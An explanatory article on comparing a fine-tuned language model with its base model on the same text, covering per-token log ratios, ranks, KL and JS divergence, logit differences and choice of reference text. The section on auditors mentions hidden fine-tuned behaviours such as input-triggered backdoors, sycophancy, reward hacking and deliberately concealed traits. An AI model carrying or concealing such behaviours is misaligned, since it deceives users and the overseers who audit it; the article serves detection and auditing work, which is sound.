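# Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model on the same text

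## What does it mean to compare two models on the same text?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Instead of training a new model from scratch for each purpose, companies and researchers usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new material such as court opinions, medical notes or sample conversations. Developers are often unsure what else fine-tuning changed besides what they intended. One way to find out is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same passage and compare the probabilities they assign at every word.

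### Tokens, loss and perplexity

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates what a language model computes with the phrase "so long and thanks for". In its drawing, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real vocabularies are far larger and consist of tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Common English words are usually single tokens, while the twelve German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy break into 27. The next-token distribution is the full list of probabilities at one point in a text. To produce it, the network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

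A language model generates text one token at a time. Software picks a token from the model's distribution over possible next tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on the tokens the model has already produced.

*Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, explains that during training the network receives the correct text so far at each position, whatever it predicted before. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.44 gives 0.82 and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. Training adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, to reduce the average loss.

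The same quantity serves to grade a finished model on a text of n tokens:

average loss = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The formula averages over tokens, so perplexities are not directly comparable between models that split the text into different tokens.

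### Base models and fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin use "base model" for the network that comes out of pretraining, the long initial phase of next-token prediction on billions of tokens, mostly from the web. In a comparison, the term must instead mean the checkpoint, or saved weights, from which the fine-tuning in question started, which may already be an assistant. If a hospital fine-tunes a chat assistant on medical advice, the right base is that assistant. Comparing the result with the raw pretrained network would mix the effects of the medical training with those of the earlier training that turned the network into an assistant.

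Fine-tuning takes several forms. Continued pretraining keeps the original objective but trains on new text, such as legal documents or writing in a poorly covered language, as if it had been added to the end of the pretraining data. Supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, trains the model on requests paired with sample answers and computes the loss only on the answer tokens. It corrects a typical failing of models that have only been pretrained, which is that they continue a request instead of answering it. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain gravity.

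In reinforcement learning from preferences, a person or another model judges which of two answers to the same request is better. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. When a program can check the response, as it can for a mathematics problem or a request to include certain keywords, developers can reward correct responses directly. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

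Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, can be used with any of these, since the term describes which numbers change, not what the model learns from. Training keeps the original weights frozen and adjusts small new matrices, whose product is added to the network's large matrices. In principle, this makes no difference to a comparison of outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) treats full fine-tuning and adapters as one operation, because both produce one new set of parameters from an existing set.

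What a change in probability can mean depends on the training objective. Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability of particular texts, so a higher probability on similar text is close to what the training optimised. A reward for correct sums doesn't specify any particular wording, so many phrasings may become more or less probable as the reward increases, and a rise in the probability of any single word is less closely tied to the aim of the training.

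### Holding the beginning constant

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model on legal opinions and compares it with the base model on the sentence "The court denied the motion". Both models receive the word "The", and each produces a probability distribution for the next token. The developer records the probability each model gave to "court", the actual next token, even if both gave another token a higher probability. Both models then receive "The court", and the process repeats to the end of the sentence. The figures below are illustrative and count each word as one token.

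| Beginning that both models receive | Next token in the text | Probability, base model | Probability, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | court | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The court | denied | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The court denied | the | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The court denied the | motion | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Over these four predictions, the base model has a perplexity of about 15 and the fine-tuned model about 4.5. An ordinary evaluation would also report these two figures. The individual rows also show where the gain came from: "court" became ten times as probable, "denied" four times and "motion" three times, while the probability of "the" did not change.

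In every row, both models are given exactly the same preceding text. They also share an architecture and a vocabulary, so they differ only in their weights, which fine-tuning changed. We can therefore attribute a difference in a same-text comparison to the fine-tuning as a whole, including its unintended effects, but not necessarily to the developer's purpose.

Supplying the text from outside is called teacher forcing, a term borrowed from training. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes how an evaluator joins a question to an answer fixed in advance and gets the predictions for the whole answer in a single pass through the network. The fixed text can also come from a model. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, takes a continuation that the fine-tuned model generated, scores it under both models, and subtracts one log probability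 from the other at each position.

When each model writes its own continuation instead, any difference after the first word on which they disagree could come from the fine-tuning or from the different text that precedes it. Suppose both models continue "The court denied the", and the base model writes "request" where the fine-tuned model writes "motion". If the base model then writes "for" and the fine-tuned model writes "to", the cause may be the legal training, or it may be ordinary English usage, since people make a request for delay and file a motion to dismiss. Given the word "motion", the base model might have written "to" as well.

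Comparing models' answers is also harder when software samples tokens at random, because one model can answer the same question in two ways. Even comparing a model with itself would then turn up differences. Ogawa and colleagues point out that the log probabilities of a supplied text involve no sampling, and that a second party can reproduce them exactly.

Comparing the answers that two models generate freely is still useful, because users see answers rather than probabilities, and a fixed text cannot show what a model would have written on its own. Kahng, Liu and Kallarackal (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, built a tool for examining the results of side-by-side evaluations, so that developers could see when and why one model does better than another. But a fixed text can reveal changes in probability that are too small to alter an answer. A token that rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001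 will still almost never appear in the output, although it has become ten times as likely. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, build on shifts of this kind, which they consider a richer signal of changed behaviour than the generated text alone.

### What an auditor wants to know, and what access it takes

An auditor here is someone who has to establish what a model learned without having trained it. Kocher and colleagues describe a situation in which a model may have several unknown behaviours at once. Some are harmless, such as a trait of style. Harmful ones include a backdoor, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input; sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user; and reward hacking, in which a model collects reward through a loophole without doing the task. The signs may be faint, appear only in rare contexts, or have been deliberately concealed.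 Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations are of limited help because they test only for what their designers had in mind.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base helps an auditor find what fine-tuning changed. Kocher and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviour the base model already had, because it typically uses a small fraction of the computing power used in pretraining. If they are right, the two models share most of their behaviour, and the auditor can focus on the differences even when nobody has disclosed what the fine-tuning was for. The conjecture is plausible for a short fine-tune on a single subject, but less certain for the long reinforcement learning now used to train reasoning models.

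Ogawa and colleagues describe an everyday case in which a company pays an outside vendor to fine-tune a model and receives the result only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns results without exposing the network. They assume what they call gray-box access, in which the auditor can submit any text and get back the log probability of each token in it. This is more than black-box access, which returns only generated text, and less than white-box access, which includes the weights. One probability per position is enough to fill in the table above. Kocher and colleagues don't need the weights either, but they also need the scores of the other tokens in the vocabulary, because they look for tokens that became likelier without appearing in the text.

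Both models must divide the text into the same tokens, or the rows of the table would not line up. This is easy to ensure because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its base's vocabulary. Identifying the base model can be harder. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, developers can name the base in the model's description, but this is optional and the site has no way to verify it.

Ogawa and colleagues tested whether log probabilities alone could show which model was derived from which. They built 25 family trees of models from three base models and seven training tasks. When they probed with the actual fine-tuning examples, their method identified a model's parent 74% of the time, against about 17% by chance in a tree of seven models. The method relies on two effects: fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, and models derived from that model inherit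 the increase. The result is good evidence that probabilities on fixed text reflect training history. But the experiment assumed that the investigator already had a list covering every task in the tree and sample texts for each, which an auditor facing an undisclosed fine-tune does not have.

### LMdiff and the term "model diffing"

In *LMDIFF*, Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues (2021) describe an interactive tool for this comparison, for which they had found only rudimentary support in existing software. One question they had in mind, given in the abstract for their 2020 NeurIPS demonstration, *LMdiff*, was which parts of a specialised text a fine-tuned model captures better than a general one. The tool colours each token of a passage red or blue according to which model predicted it better, by probability or by rank. It also searches large collections for the passages on which two models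 differ most.

The term "model diffing" predates the tool and originally had a different emphasis. In programming, a diff is a list of the changes between two versions of a file, which programmers review instead of rereading the whole program. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of reviewing a model's safety in the same way to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The term appeared publicly in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, in which Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), wrote up the thinking of Olah, the team's leader. The post describes model diffing as a systematic way to determine how models differ in their high-level concepts.

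To look for those concepts inside the network, Lindsey and colleagues extracted a million features (recurring patterns of internal activity) from the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between four and five thousand specific to each model, most of which they could not readily interpret. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents model diffing mainly as a comparison of internal activity. But Kempf and colleagues apply the term to differences in behaviour, and Kocher and colleagues apply it to differences in output scores, so the term now also covers comparing two models on the same text.

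Strobelt and colleagues offered their tool as a source of hypotheses for later statistical study and wrote that it could not supply "definite proofs". In one example, they compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller network trained to replicate GPT-2's output. On a common-sense question, GPT-2 ranked the correct answer third among all tokens and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th. This result concerns only one question, and it does not show why the smaller model lost this piece of knowledge or whether it lost related knowledge too.

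The same caution applies to the court sentence. The probability of "motion" would rise whether the fine-tuned model had learned how judges reason or had only picked up which words lawyers use. The central difficulty of the method since LMdiff has remained how far a difference in probability is evidence of what the fine-tuning achieved.

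## How is the difference at each token measured?

Two next-token distributions can differ in several ways at once, and no single number captures all of them. An auditor can compare the probability each model assigns to the actual next word, the order in which each model ranks the candidates, or the full distributions. An invented example shows how these measures relate. Both models receive "The judge granted the", the next word in the text is "motion", and the vocabulary contains only four words.

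| Candidate | Probability, base model | Probability, fine-tuned model | Difference in probability | Log ratio | Rank, base model | Rank, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.51 | 1 | 2 |
| motion (actual next word) | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 | +0.88 | 2 | 1 |
| divorce | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.63 | 3 | 3 |
| wish | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −1.61 | 4 | 4 |

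### Probabilities and log ratios

The difference in probability is a plain subtraction:

difference in probability = p_fine-tuned(token) − p_base(token)

The difference in probability for "motion" is 0.35, so the fine-tuned model would choose the word about 35 more times in 100 random draws. This measure is easy to read, but it stays small for unlikely words even when their probability changes by a large factor. A token that rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, has a difference of only 0.0009. The difference also depends heavily on the starting probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives advice on experiments in which researchers overwrite part of a model's internal activity and observe the output. It notes that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

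The log ratio compares the two probabilities by division:

log ratio = log [p_fine-tuned(token) / p_base(token)]

"Motion" became 2.4 times as likely, so its log ratio is the natural logarithm of 2.4, or 0.88 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A tenfold rise in probability has a log ratio of 2.30 nats, whether it is from 0.0001 to 0.001 or from 0.05 to 0.5. For the actual next token, the log ratio is also the amount by which fine-tuning reduced the loss at that position.

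When a word's probability is already close to 1, however, the log ratio hardly changes. If the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the log ratio is only 0.01, although the chance of any other word has shrunk ten-thousandfold. The log odds, log [p / (1 − p)], show this change clearly, rising by 9.2. They also correspond closely to the network's logits. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) proves that adding c to one token's logit, with the others unchanged, raises that token's log odds by exactly c. In the example, the log odds of "motion" rise by 1.50.

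All of these figures describe only one word, "motion". A log ratio of 0.88 doesn't show whether fine-tuning pushed "motion" up or pushed its competitors down, an ambiguity that Heimersheim and Nanda also describe for log probabilities within a single model. It also doesn't show whether other legal words rose along with "motion".

### Why LMdiff added ranks

A token's rank is its place when all tokens are sorted by score. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) gives the formula for a base model, and the same one works for either model:

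rank(token) = 1 + number of tokens with a higher logit

rank shift = rank in base model − rank in fine-tuned model

"Motion" goes from second place to first, a shift of 1. Strobelt and colleagues included ranks in LMdiff because a scaling factor easily changes probabilities. The softmax function can multiply every logit by a number β before converting them to probabilities, and a larger β sharpens the distribution. Doubling the base model's logits in the example would raise "request" from 0.50 to 0.72 and lower "motion" from 0.25 to 0.18, but the four words would stay in the same order. If fine-tuning had done only this, the log ratio for "motion" would be −0.32 even though its rank had not changed.

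Using the same β for both models removes the part of this problem that comes from software settings. But training can enlarge the logits themselves, which has the same effect as raising β. *Temperature* is the usual name for 1/β. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) explains, it divides every logit by the same constant, so it preserves the ranking of possible next tokens, whatever text comes before.

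Fine-tuning changes how confident models are. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning improved accuracy by 3.7% but increased calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) by 13.1%. This is a good reason not to treat every log ratio as a change of preference, though it does not prove that a single scaling factor accounts for the change in confidence.

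Another remedy is to estimate the scaling factor and remove it. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) does this for models fine-tuned by different methods, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

Over 280,908 positions, multiplying each model's logits by a single number, 1.08 or 1.10, was enough to match its average entropy to that of a chosen reference model. An auditor could make the same correction before comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. In the judge example, the base model's entropy is 1.21 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.95. Multiplying the base logits by about 1.69 makes the entropies equal, but it also lowers the base probability of "motion" to 0.21. The log ratio for "motion" is then 1.07 instead of 0.88, so a general gain in confidence cannot explain why "motion" rose.

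### What ranks leave out

Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change their ranks, because ranks depend only on order. In the example, "wish" lost four fifths of its probability and stayed fourth. "Motion" moved from second to first, and would have done the same if it had only risen from 0.37 to 0.38 while "request" fell from 0.38 to 0.37. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against discrete measures because such measures jump when a token crosses a threshold and stay the same when a large change doesn't cross one.

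Near the bottom of a model's ranking of tokens by probability, a negligible change in probability can move a token by thousands of places, because vocabularies often contain 100,000 tokens or more and thousands of them have almost no probability. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse but Critical* that some tokens that climb from far down the base model's ranking may still have very little probability after training.

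LMdiff therefore offers a clamped version, which treats every rank beyond 50 as 50:

clamped rank shift = min(rank in base model, 50) − min(rank in fine-tuned model, 50)

Strobelt and colleagues argue that the difference between ranks 1 and 5 matters more than the difference between 44 and 60, and report that clamping brings up more interesting examples. Clamping ranks at 50 keeps any shift from exceeding 49, so the answer that GPT-2 ranked third and DistilGPT-2 ranked 466th counts as a difference of 47 places instead of 463. But the step from 44 to 60 still counts as 6, more than the 4 for the step from 1 to 5. Clamping also erases any movement entirely below rank 50. A word that climbs from 5,000th to 60th scores zero, although such a rise may be an early sign of what the model was trained on.

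*The Imitation Game* (2026) instead uses a ratio, dividing the token's rank in the base model by its rank in the trained model. A token that rises from fifth to first scores 5, and one that rises from 60th to 44th scores 1.4. This is closer to the intuition behind clamping and needs no cut-off. The paper applies the ratio only to tokens that the base model ranked below third, which it treats as tokens the base model was unlikely to produce.

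Overlap compares the top of the two lists and ignores which word came next:

top-ten overlap = number of tokens in both models' top ten / 10

LMdiff reports how many of the top ten tokens differ between the two models, rather than how many they share. Overlap is useful for finding out whether fine-tuning added new candidates to the list or only reordered the old ones. It ignores order and probability within the list, and its value depends on how long the list is. In the example, overlap is zero for a list of one token and complete for a list of two.

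### KL and JS divergence

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. It takes the log ratio of every token and averages them, weighting each by its probability in one of the models. The choice of model gives two different quantities:

KL of fine-tuned from base = Σ p_fine-tuned(token) × log [p_fine-tuned(token) / p_base(token)]

KL of base from fine-tuned = Σ p_base(token) × log [p_base(token) / p_fine-tuned(token)]

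In the first direction, "motion" contributes 0.60 × 0.88, or 0.525. The words that became less likely contribute −0.153, −0.050 and −0.032, and the total is 0.29 nats. The second direction also gives 0.29 here, but the two usually differ, and the gap grows when one model gives almost no probability to a word that is plausible under the other. If the fine-tuned model gave "wish" only 0.001 and "divorce" 0.099, the KL divergence of fine-tuned from base would be 0.33 and the KL divergence of base from fine-tuned would be 0.56. The second is larger because it weights the drop in "wish" by the word's probability under the base model, 0.10. The first direction grows fastest in the opposite case, when fine-tuning makes a word likely that had almost no probability under the base model.

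Strobelt and colleagues left KL divergence out of LMdiff's final interface because they found the numbers too hard to interpret. For example, a value of 0.29 does not show which word changed. KL divergence is never negative, so its sign cannot show which model is favoured. It also has no maximum to help a user judge whether 0.29 is large.

KL divergence's lack of a maximum also causes problems when it is averaged. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), a study of how supplied documents influence a model's answer, rejects KL divergence partly because a few positions with tiny denominators can dominate the score of a whole sentence. How much this matters depends on the models and the text. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) compares one model's predictions on different test questions, using the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the model OLMo 2 7B, restricting the calculation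 to the 50 most likely tokens changed the results little on most tests, so the less likely tokens had little effect there.

Some researchers compute KL divergence over a short list of tokens. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) takes the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one in each model, and compares only those. This saves memory but misses any token that fine-tuning pushed off the list. With a two-word list, the judge example gives 0.23 instead of 0.29 and leaves out the collapse in the probability of "wish".

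JS divergence avoids extreme values by comparing each model with the average of the two:

M = ½ (p_base + p_fine-tuned)

JS = ½ × (KL of base from M) + ½ × (KL of fine-tuned from M)

In the example, M is 0.40, 0.425, 0.115 and 0.06, and the JS divergence is 0.07 nats. That is about a tenth of the maximum, log 2 (0.69), which is reached when the two distributions don't overlap. Meng and colleagues chose JS divergence for comparing base models with models trained by reinforcement learning because it is symmetric, its upper limit stops single positions from dominating an average, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. They needed the last property because they cut each distribution down to its most likely tokens, as the software did when generating text.

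Although JS divergence is stable, it has drawbacks. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that it discards the direction of a change, while the log ratio keeps it as a sign. JS divergence also barely registers changes in rare words. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a log ratio of 2.30 but adds only about 0.0002 nats to the JS divergence. JS divergence is useful for finding where in a text two models disagree, but an auditor needs the log ratio to find which unlikely words have become more likely.

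### Differences in logits

Kocher and colleagues work with the raw scores:

logit difference = logit in fine-tuned model − logit in base model

This looks like the most direct measure of all, but a logit has no fixed zero point. The softmax function depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves the converse as well: if two sets of logits give the same distribution, they differ only by one constant in each context, meaning after each particular beginning. It follows that

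logit difference = log ratio + c

where c is the same for every token in the context and can change from one context to the next.

If c is 2 in the judge example, the logit differences are 1.49 for "request", 2.88 for "motion", 1.37 for "divorce" and 0.39 for "wish". All four are positive, although three of the words became less likely. Because c shifts every word equally, it doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a context. Kocher and colleagues use such a ranking to list the tokens whose logits rose most in each context, then count how often each token appears on these lists. They note that log probabilities would work equally well. The gap between two tokens doesn't depend on c either, so "motion" gained 1.39 more than "request" whatever the value of c.

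Averaging logit differences across contexts can mislead, because the average includes a different constant from each context. In a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, Kocher and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 2.94 for "cake" and 0.67 for "Applied" over 30,000 contexts. Both means contain the same constants, so "cake" gained 2.27 on "Applied" on average. But we can't tell from the 0.67 alone whether "Applied" became more likely. Averages from two texts aren't comparable either, because their constants may differ. Log ratios have none of these problems, and anyone with the full set of logits can compute them.

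Kocher and colleagues also report that ranking tokens by their mean or median logit difference gave noisy or null results. The constant cannot explain this for the mean, because it shifts every token's mean equally. A few contexts with extreme values are a more likely cause. A variant that counts how often a token's logit difference is above zero does depend on the constant, but it still found many relevant tokens, so the constants were evidently too small to spoil it.

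Some models pass their logits through a function that caps extreme values before the softmax. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) shows that adding a constant to the logits before such a cap changes the predictions, so for these models the equation above holds only for scores read after the cap.

In interpretability research, "logit difference" also means the gap between two tokens' logits in a single model. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this quantity most when measures disagree. More broadly, they advise computing several measures, since each takes little compute once the models have run, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one alone. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used KL divergence and rank shift to compare two training methods, and both measures agreed on which method had changed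 the model more.

### From one token to a whole text

The natural way to summarize the differences across a text is to average them over its positions. The average log ratio equals the fall in average loss from the base model to the fine-tuned model. In the sentence "The court denied the motion", fine-tuning made the four predicted words 10, 4, 1 and 3 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios average 1.20. Raising e to that power gives 3.3, which is the base model's perplexity of 15 divided by the fine-tuned model's 4.5.

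An average of log ratios can be zero even when the probabilities have changed a lot, because increases and decreases cancel. KL and JS divergence are never negative, so they can't cancel, but their averages still don't show how the change is distributed across positions. For example, a JS divergence of 0.5 at two positions in a hundred and zero elsewhere gives the same average as 0.01 everywhere. Meng and colleagues found that divergence was close to zero at most positions in their reinforcement-learning models, so for models like theirs, an average should be reported with a maximum or a high percentile.

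*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives the KL divergence between two models' distributions over entire texts, which equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token if the first model in the comparison generated the texts. When the fine-tuned model wrote the passages by unrestricted sampling, adding up the per-token divergences of fine-tuned from base therefore estimates the overall divergence between the models. The log ratios of the actual tokens estimate the same quantity less precisely, but they require only one probability per position from each model. On a newspaper article, the sum of the per-token KL divergences still describes how the models differ on that article, but it doesn't estimate their overall divergence.

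LMdiff has one view for a single text and another for a whole corpus. In the instance view, the user types or selects a passage. Step plots show the probability and rank that each model gave to every token, and a histogram shows how the chosen measure is distributed over the passage. Clicking on a token shows both models' top predictions at that point. The global view scores thousands of passages by rank shift, clamped rank shift, difference in probability or the number of differing top-ten tokens, using either the average or the maximum over each passage. A histogram shows the scores for the whole corpus and marks outliers that the user may want to open in the instance view. The software stores each model's results for a corpus, so users can compare any two compatible models within seconds.

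*LLMbench* (2026) describes a later tool that plots two models' entropy at each token position as overlaid curves. The curves make it easy to find places where one model is much less certain than the other, but they do not show where both models are equally confident about different words.

### Why both models must use the same tokens

Both models must divide a text in the same way, and Strobelt and colleagues also require special tokens, such as a marker for the start of a text, to appear in the same places. An extra marker would give one model a different context at every position.

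Two models that split text into different tokens can still be compared on the probability they give a whole word. Suppose one model has "denied" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.02, while another splits it into "den", with a probability of 0.04, and "ied", with 0.50. Multiplying the second model's probabilities also gives 0.02. The total log probability of a whole text can be compared in the same way, but the other measures can't. KL divergence, JS divergence and overlap all require matching entries, and where the first model's list contains "denied", the second's contains "den", which might also begin "denounced". Ranks aren't comparable either, because tenth place among 50,000 tokens does not mean the same as tenth place among 200,000. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a technique for collecting parallel logits, published by Jiralerspong and Bricken in 2025, might extend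 their method to models with different tokens if combined with a way of aligning them.

Developers sometimes add a few tokens during fine-tuning, for instance to mark the turns in a conversation. If the new tokens do not change how ordinary text is split into tokens, an auditor can remove their probabilities from the fine-tuned model's output and rescale the rest to add up to one.

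## Which text should the two models read?

The result of the comparison depends on the text. A model fine-tuned on court opinions may do much better than its base on a new judgment but worse on a recipe. An auditor therefore has to decide what question to answer before choosing a reference text suited to it.

| Reference text | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from the training domain | Does the fine-tuned model predict this kind of text better? | The model may have memorised some of the texts |
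| Human text from elsewhere | What did fine-tuning change outside its subject? | The auditor has to guess where to look |
| Random web text | What changed, if nobody has disclosed the training domain? | It may never call for the trained behaviour |
| Text written by the fine-tuned model | Where does the fine-tuned model depart from what its base would write? | It favours the fine-tuned model |
| Text written by the base model | Which habits of the base model became less likely? | It favours the base model |

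Random web text can work, though it is a less obvious choice than text from the training domain, because narrow fine-tuning often affects predictions on unrelated subjects. Kocher and colleagues explain that a model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated passages. Their default is the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. In tests on one small, narrowly fine-tuned model, a few hundred documents were enough, as were about ten tokens from each of 1,000 documents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found similar traces in the internal activity of narrowly fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text.

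Random text is less useful for finding behaviour that appears only in certain situations. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They used two automated methods to compare its answers to 1,000 real user requests with the original model's answers, and neither method found the assumption. Only a few of the requests gave the model an occasion to reveal it, and even then it rarely did. A fixed reference text can also miss a behaviour if none of its passages resembles the situation in which the behaviour appears. Kocher and colleagues suggest using a varied collection of texts, or texts on a particular topic if the auditor already suspects that topic. They also found that text in another language exposed further trained traits.

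Text written by one of the models covers situations that web pages rarely contain, such as the opening of a refusal. It helps find the words where the two models' predictions differ. But it cannot show which model predicts better, because each model has an advantage on its own text.

### Why each model looks better on its own writing

Call whoever or whatever wrote the text the source, and let p_source(text) be the probability that the source produces a given text. The log ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Its expected value is:

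expected log ratio = Σ p_source(text) × log [p_fine-tuned(text) / p_base(text)]

Dividing both probabilities inside the logarithm by p_source(text) splits this into two KL divergences:

expected log ratio = KL of source from base − KL of source from fine-tuned

The expected log ratio is therefore positive when the fine-tuned model is closer to the source than the base model is. With human authors as the source, either model can come out ahead. If the fine-tuned model is the source, however, the second term is the divergence of a distribution from itself, which is zero. If the base model is the source, the first term is zero. This leaves:

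on text from the fine-tuned model: expected log ratio = KL of fine-tuned from base ≥ 0

on text from the base model: expected log ratio = −KL of base from fine-tuned ≤ 0

KL divergence cannot be negative because log x is never greater than x − 1. When text is sampled from the fine-tuned model, the expected value of log [p_base / p_fine-tuned] is therefore at most the expected value of p_base / p_fine-tuned − 1, which is at most zero because the base model's probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence of fine-tuned from base is the expected value of that log with the sign reversed, so it is zero or more. It is zero only if the two models give every text the same probability.

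In the judge example, the KL divergence was 0.29 in both directions, so the log ratio averages +0.29 if the fine-tuned model writes the next word many times. If the base model writes it, "motion" comes up less often and "request" more often, and the average is −0.29. The two models are the same in both cases, and only the one writing the text has changed. These are averages, so the log ratio of a single passage can have the opposite sign. The fine-tuned model picks a word with a negative log ratio 40% of the time.

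Strobelt and colleagues used LMdiff to compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it, on a passage that GPT-2 had generated. GPT-2 gave almost every token an equal or higher probability than DistilGPT-2 did. They suggest that this pattern could identify which of several similar models wrote a text, though they could not test the idea at scale. Any model is mathematically expected to have an advantage on its own text, so this result is not evidence that GPT-2 is the better model.

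The derivation is exact only for unmodified sampling, in which the software draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. Software often sharpens the distribution or discards unlikely tokens first. The text then comes from a third distribution that matches neither model, and the expected log ratio can have either sign. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of the most likely next word from 0.50 to 0.40, and the word is still the most likely. If the software always picks the most likely word, it will pick this one, and the log ratio for the word will be −0.22 even though the fine-tuned model generated it. The GPT-2 texts supplied with LMdiff came from a version with 762 million parameters, using software that limited each choice to the 40 most likely tokens. If the passage in the illustration came from this collection, the derivation applies to it only approximately.

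An auditor who needs model-written text can have both models write some and report the results for each model's text separately. In studies of chat models that use the aligned model's own answers, a positive average log ratio does not show that training succeeded.

### Measuring distance on human text

Human text gives neither model this built-in advantage. But the average log ratio on human text shows only which model fits that text better, not how far apart the two models are. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* derives a way to estimate the distance without generating text from every model. If both models approximate the source of the text well, the variance of the log ratio across texts is about twice the KL divergence between the models.

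In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) applied this estimate to 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models from the same family. The researchers used 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for pretraining. They got very similar estimates from other random samples of the Pile, but did not test text from a different domain. The 0.40 figure is therefore reliable for text like the Pile, but could be quite different for poetry or medical notes.

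### Searching for the texts on which the models differ most

An auditor can use software to search for passages instead of choosing them by hand. LMdiff shows the user the 50 passages in a corpus that score highest on each measure. This is a quick way to find something worth investigating, but the passages are not typical of the corpus, because they are selected for their high scores.

Suppose the average log ratio per token is normally distributed across a corpus of 10,000 passages, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The 50 passages with the highest averages will have a mean of about 0.68. Someone who saw only those 50 would think the difference between the models was almost seven times as large as it is.

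The search can also lead the auditor to a false explanation. Each score is reproducible, but the auditor has to guess why a passage scored high. If several of the top 50 passages happen to concern surgery, the auditor may conclude that fine-tuning changed how the model deals with surgery, even though new passages about surgery might average 0.10 like everything else. *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (2025) points out that any set of texts has sampling error because it is drawn from a larger population. Picking the extremes makes this worse, because it favours passages whose accidental features all push the score in the same direction.

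The remedy is to form a hypothesis on one set of texts and test it on another. Kempf and colleagues did this with generated answers, using 1,000 requests to find differences and 500 new ones to check them. One of their hypotheses was that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave more harmful advice than the original. On the new requests, predicting the model from this hypothesis was correct every time the hypothesis applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of them.

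Extreme passages may also be irrelevant to the auditor's question. Strobelt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned on scientific papers, using BioLang, a corpus of 12 million biomedical abstracts and figure captions. The top-ranked examples were repetitive nonsense strings with severe encoding errors, which the original GPT-2 predicted much better than the fine-tuned version did. Strobelt and colleagues recommend removing such faulty examples from the corpus. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that training on scientific papers had made the model worse at biomedical writing.

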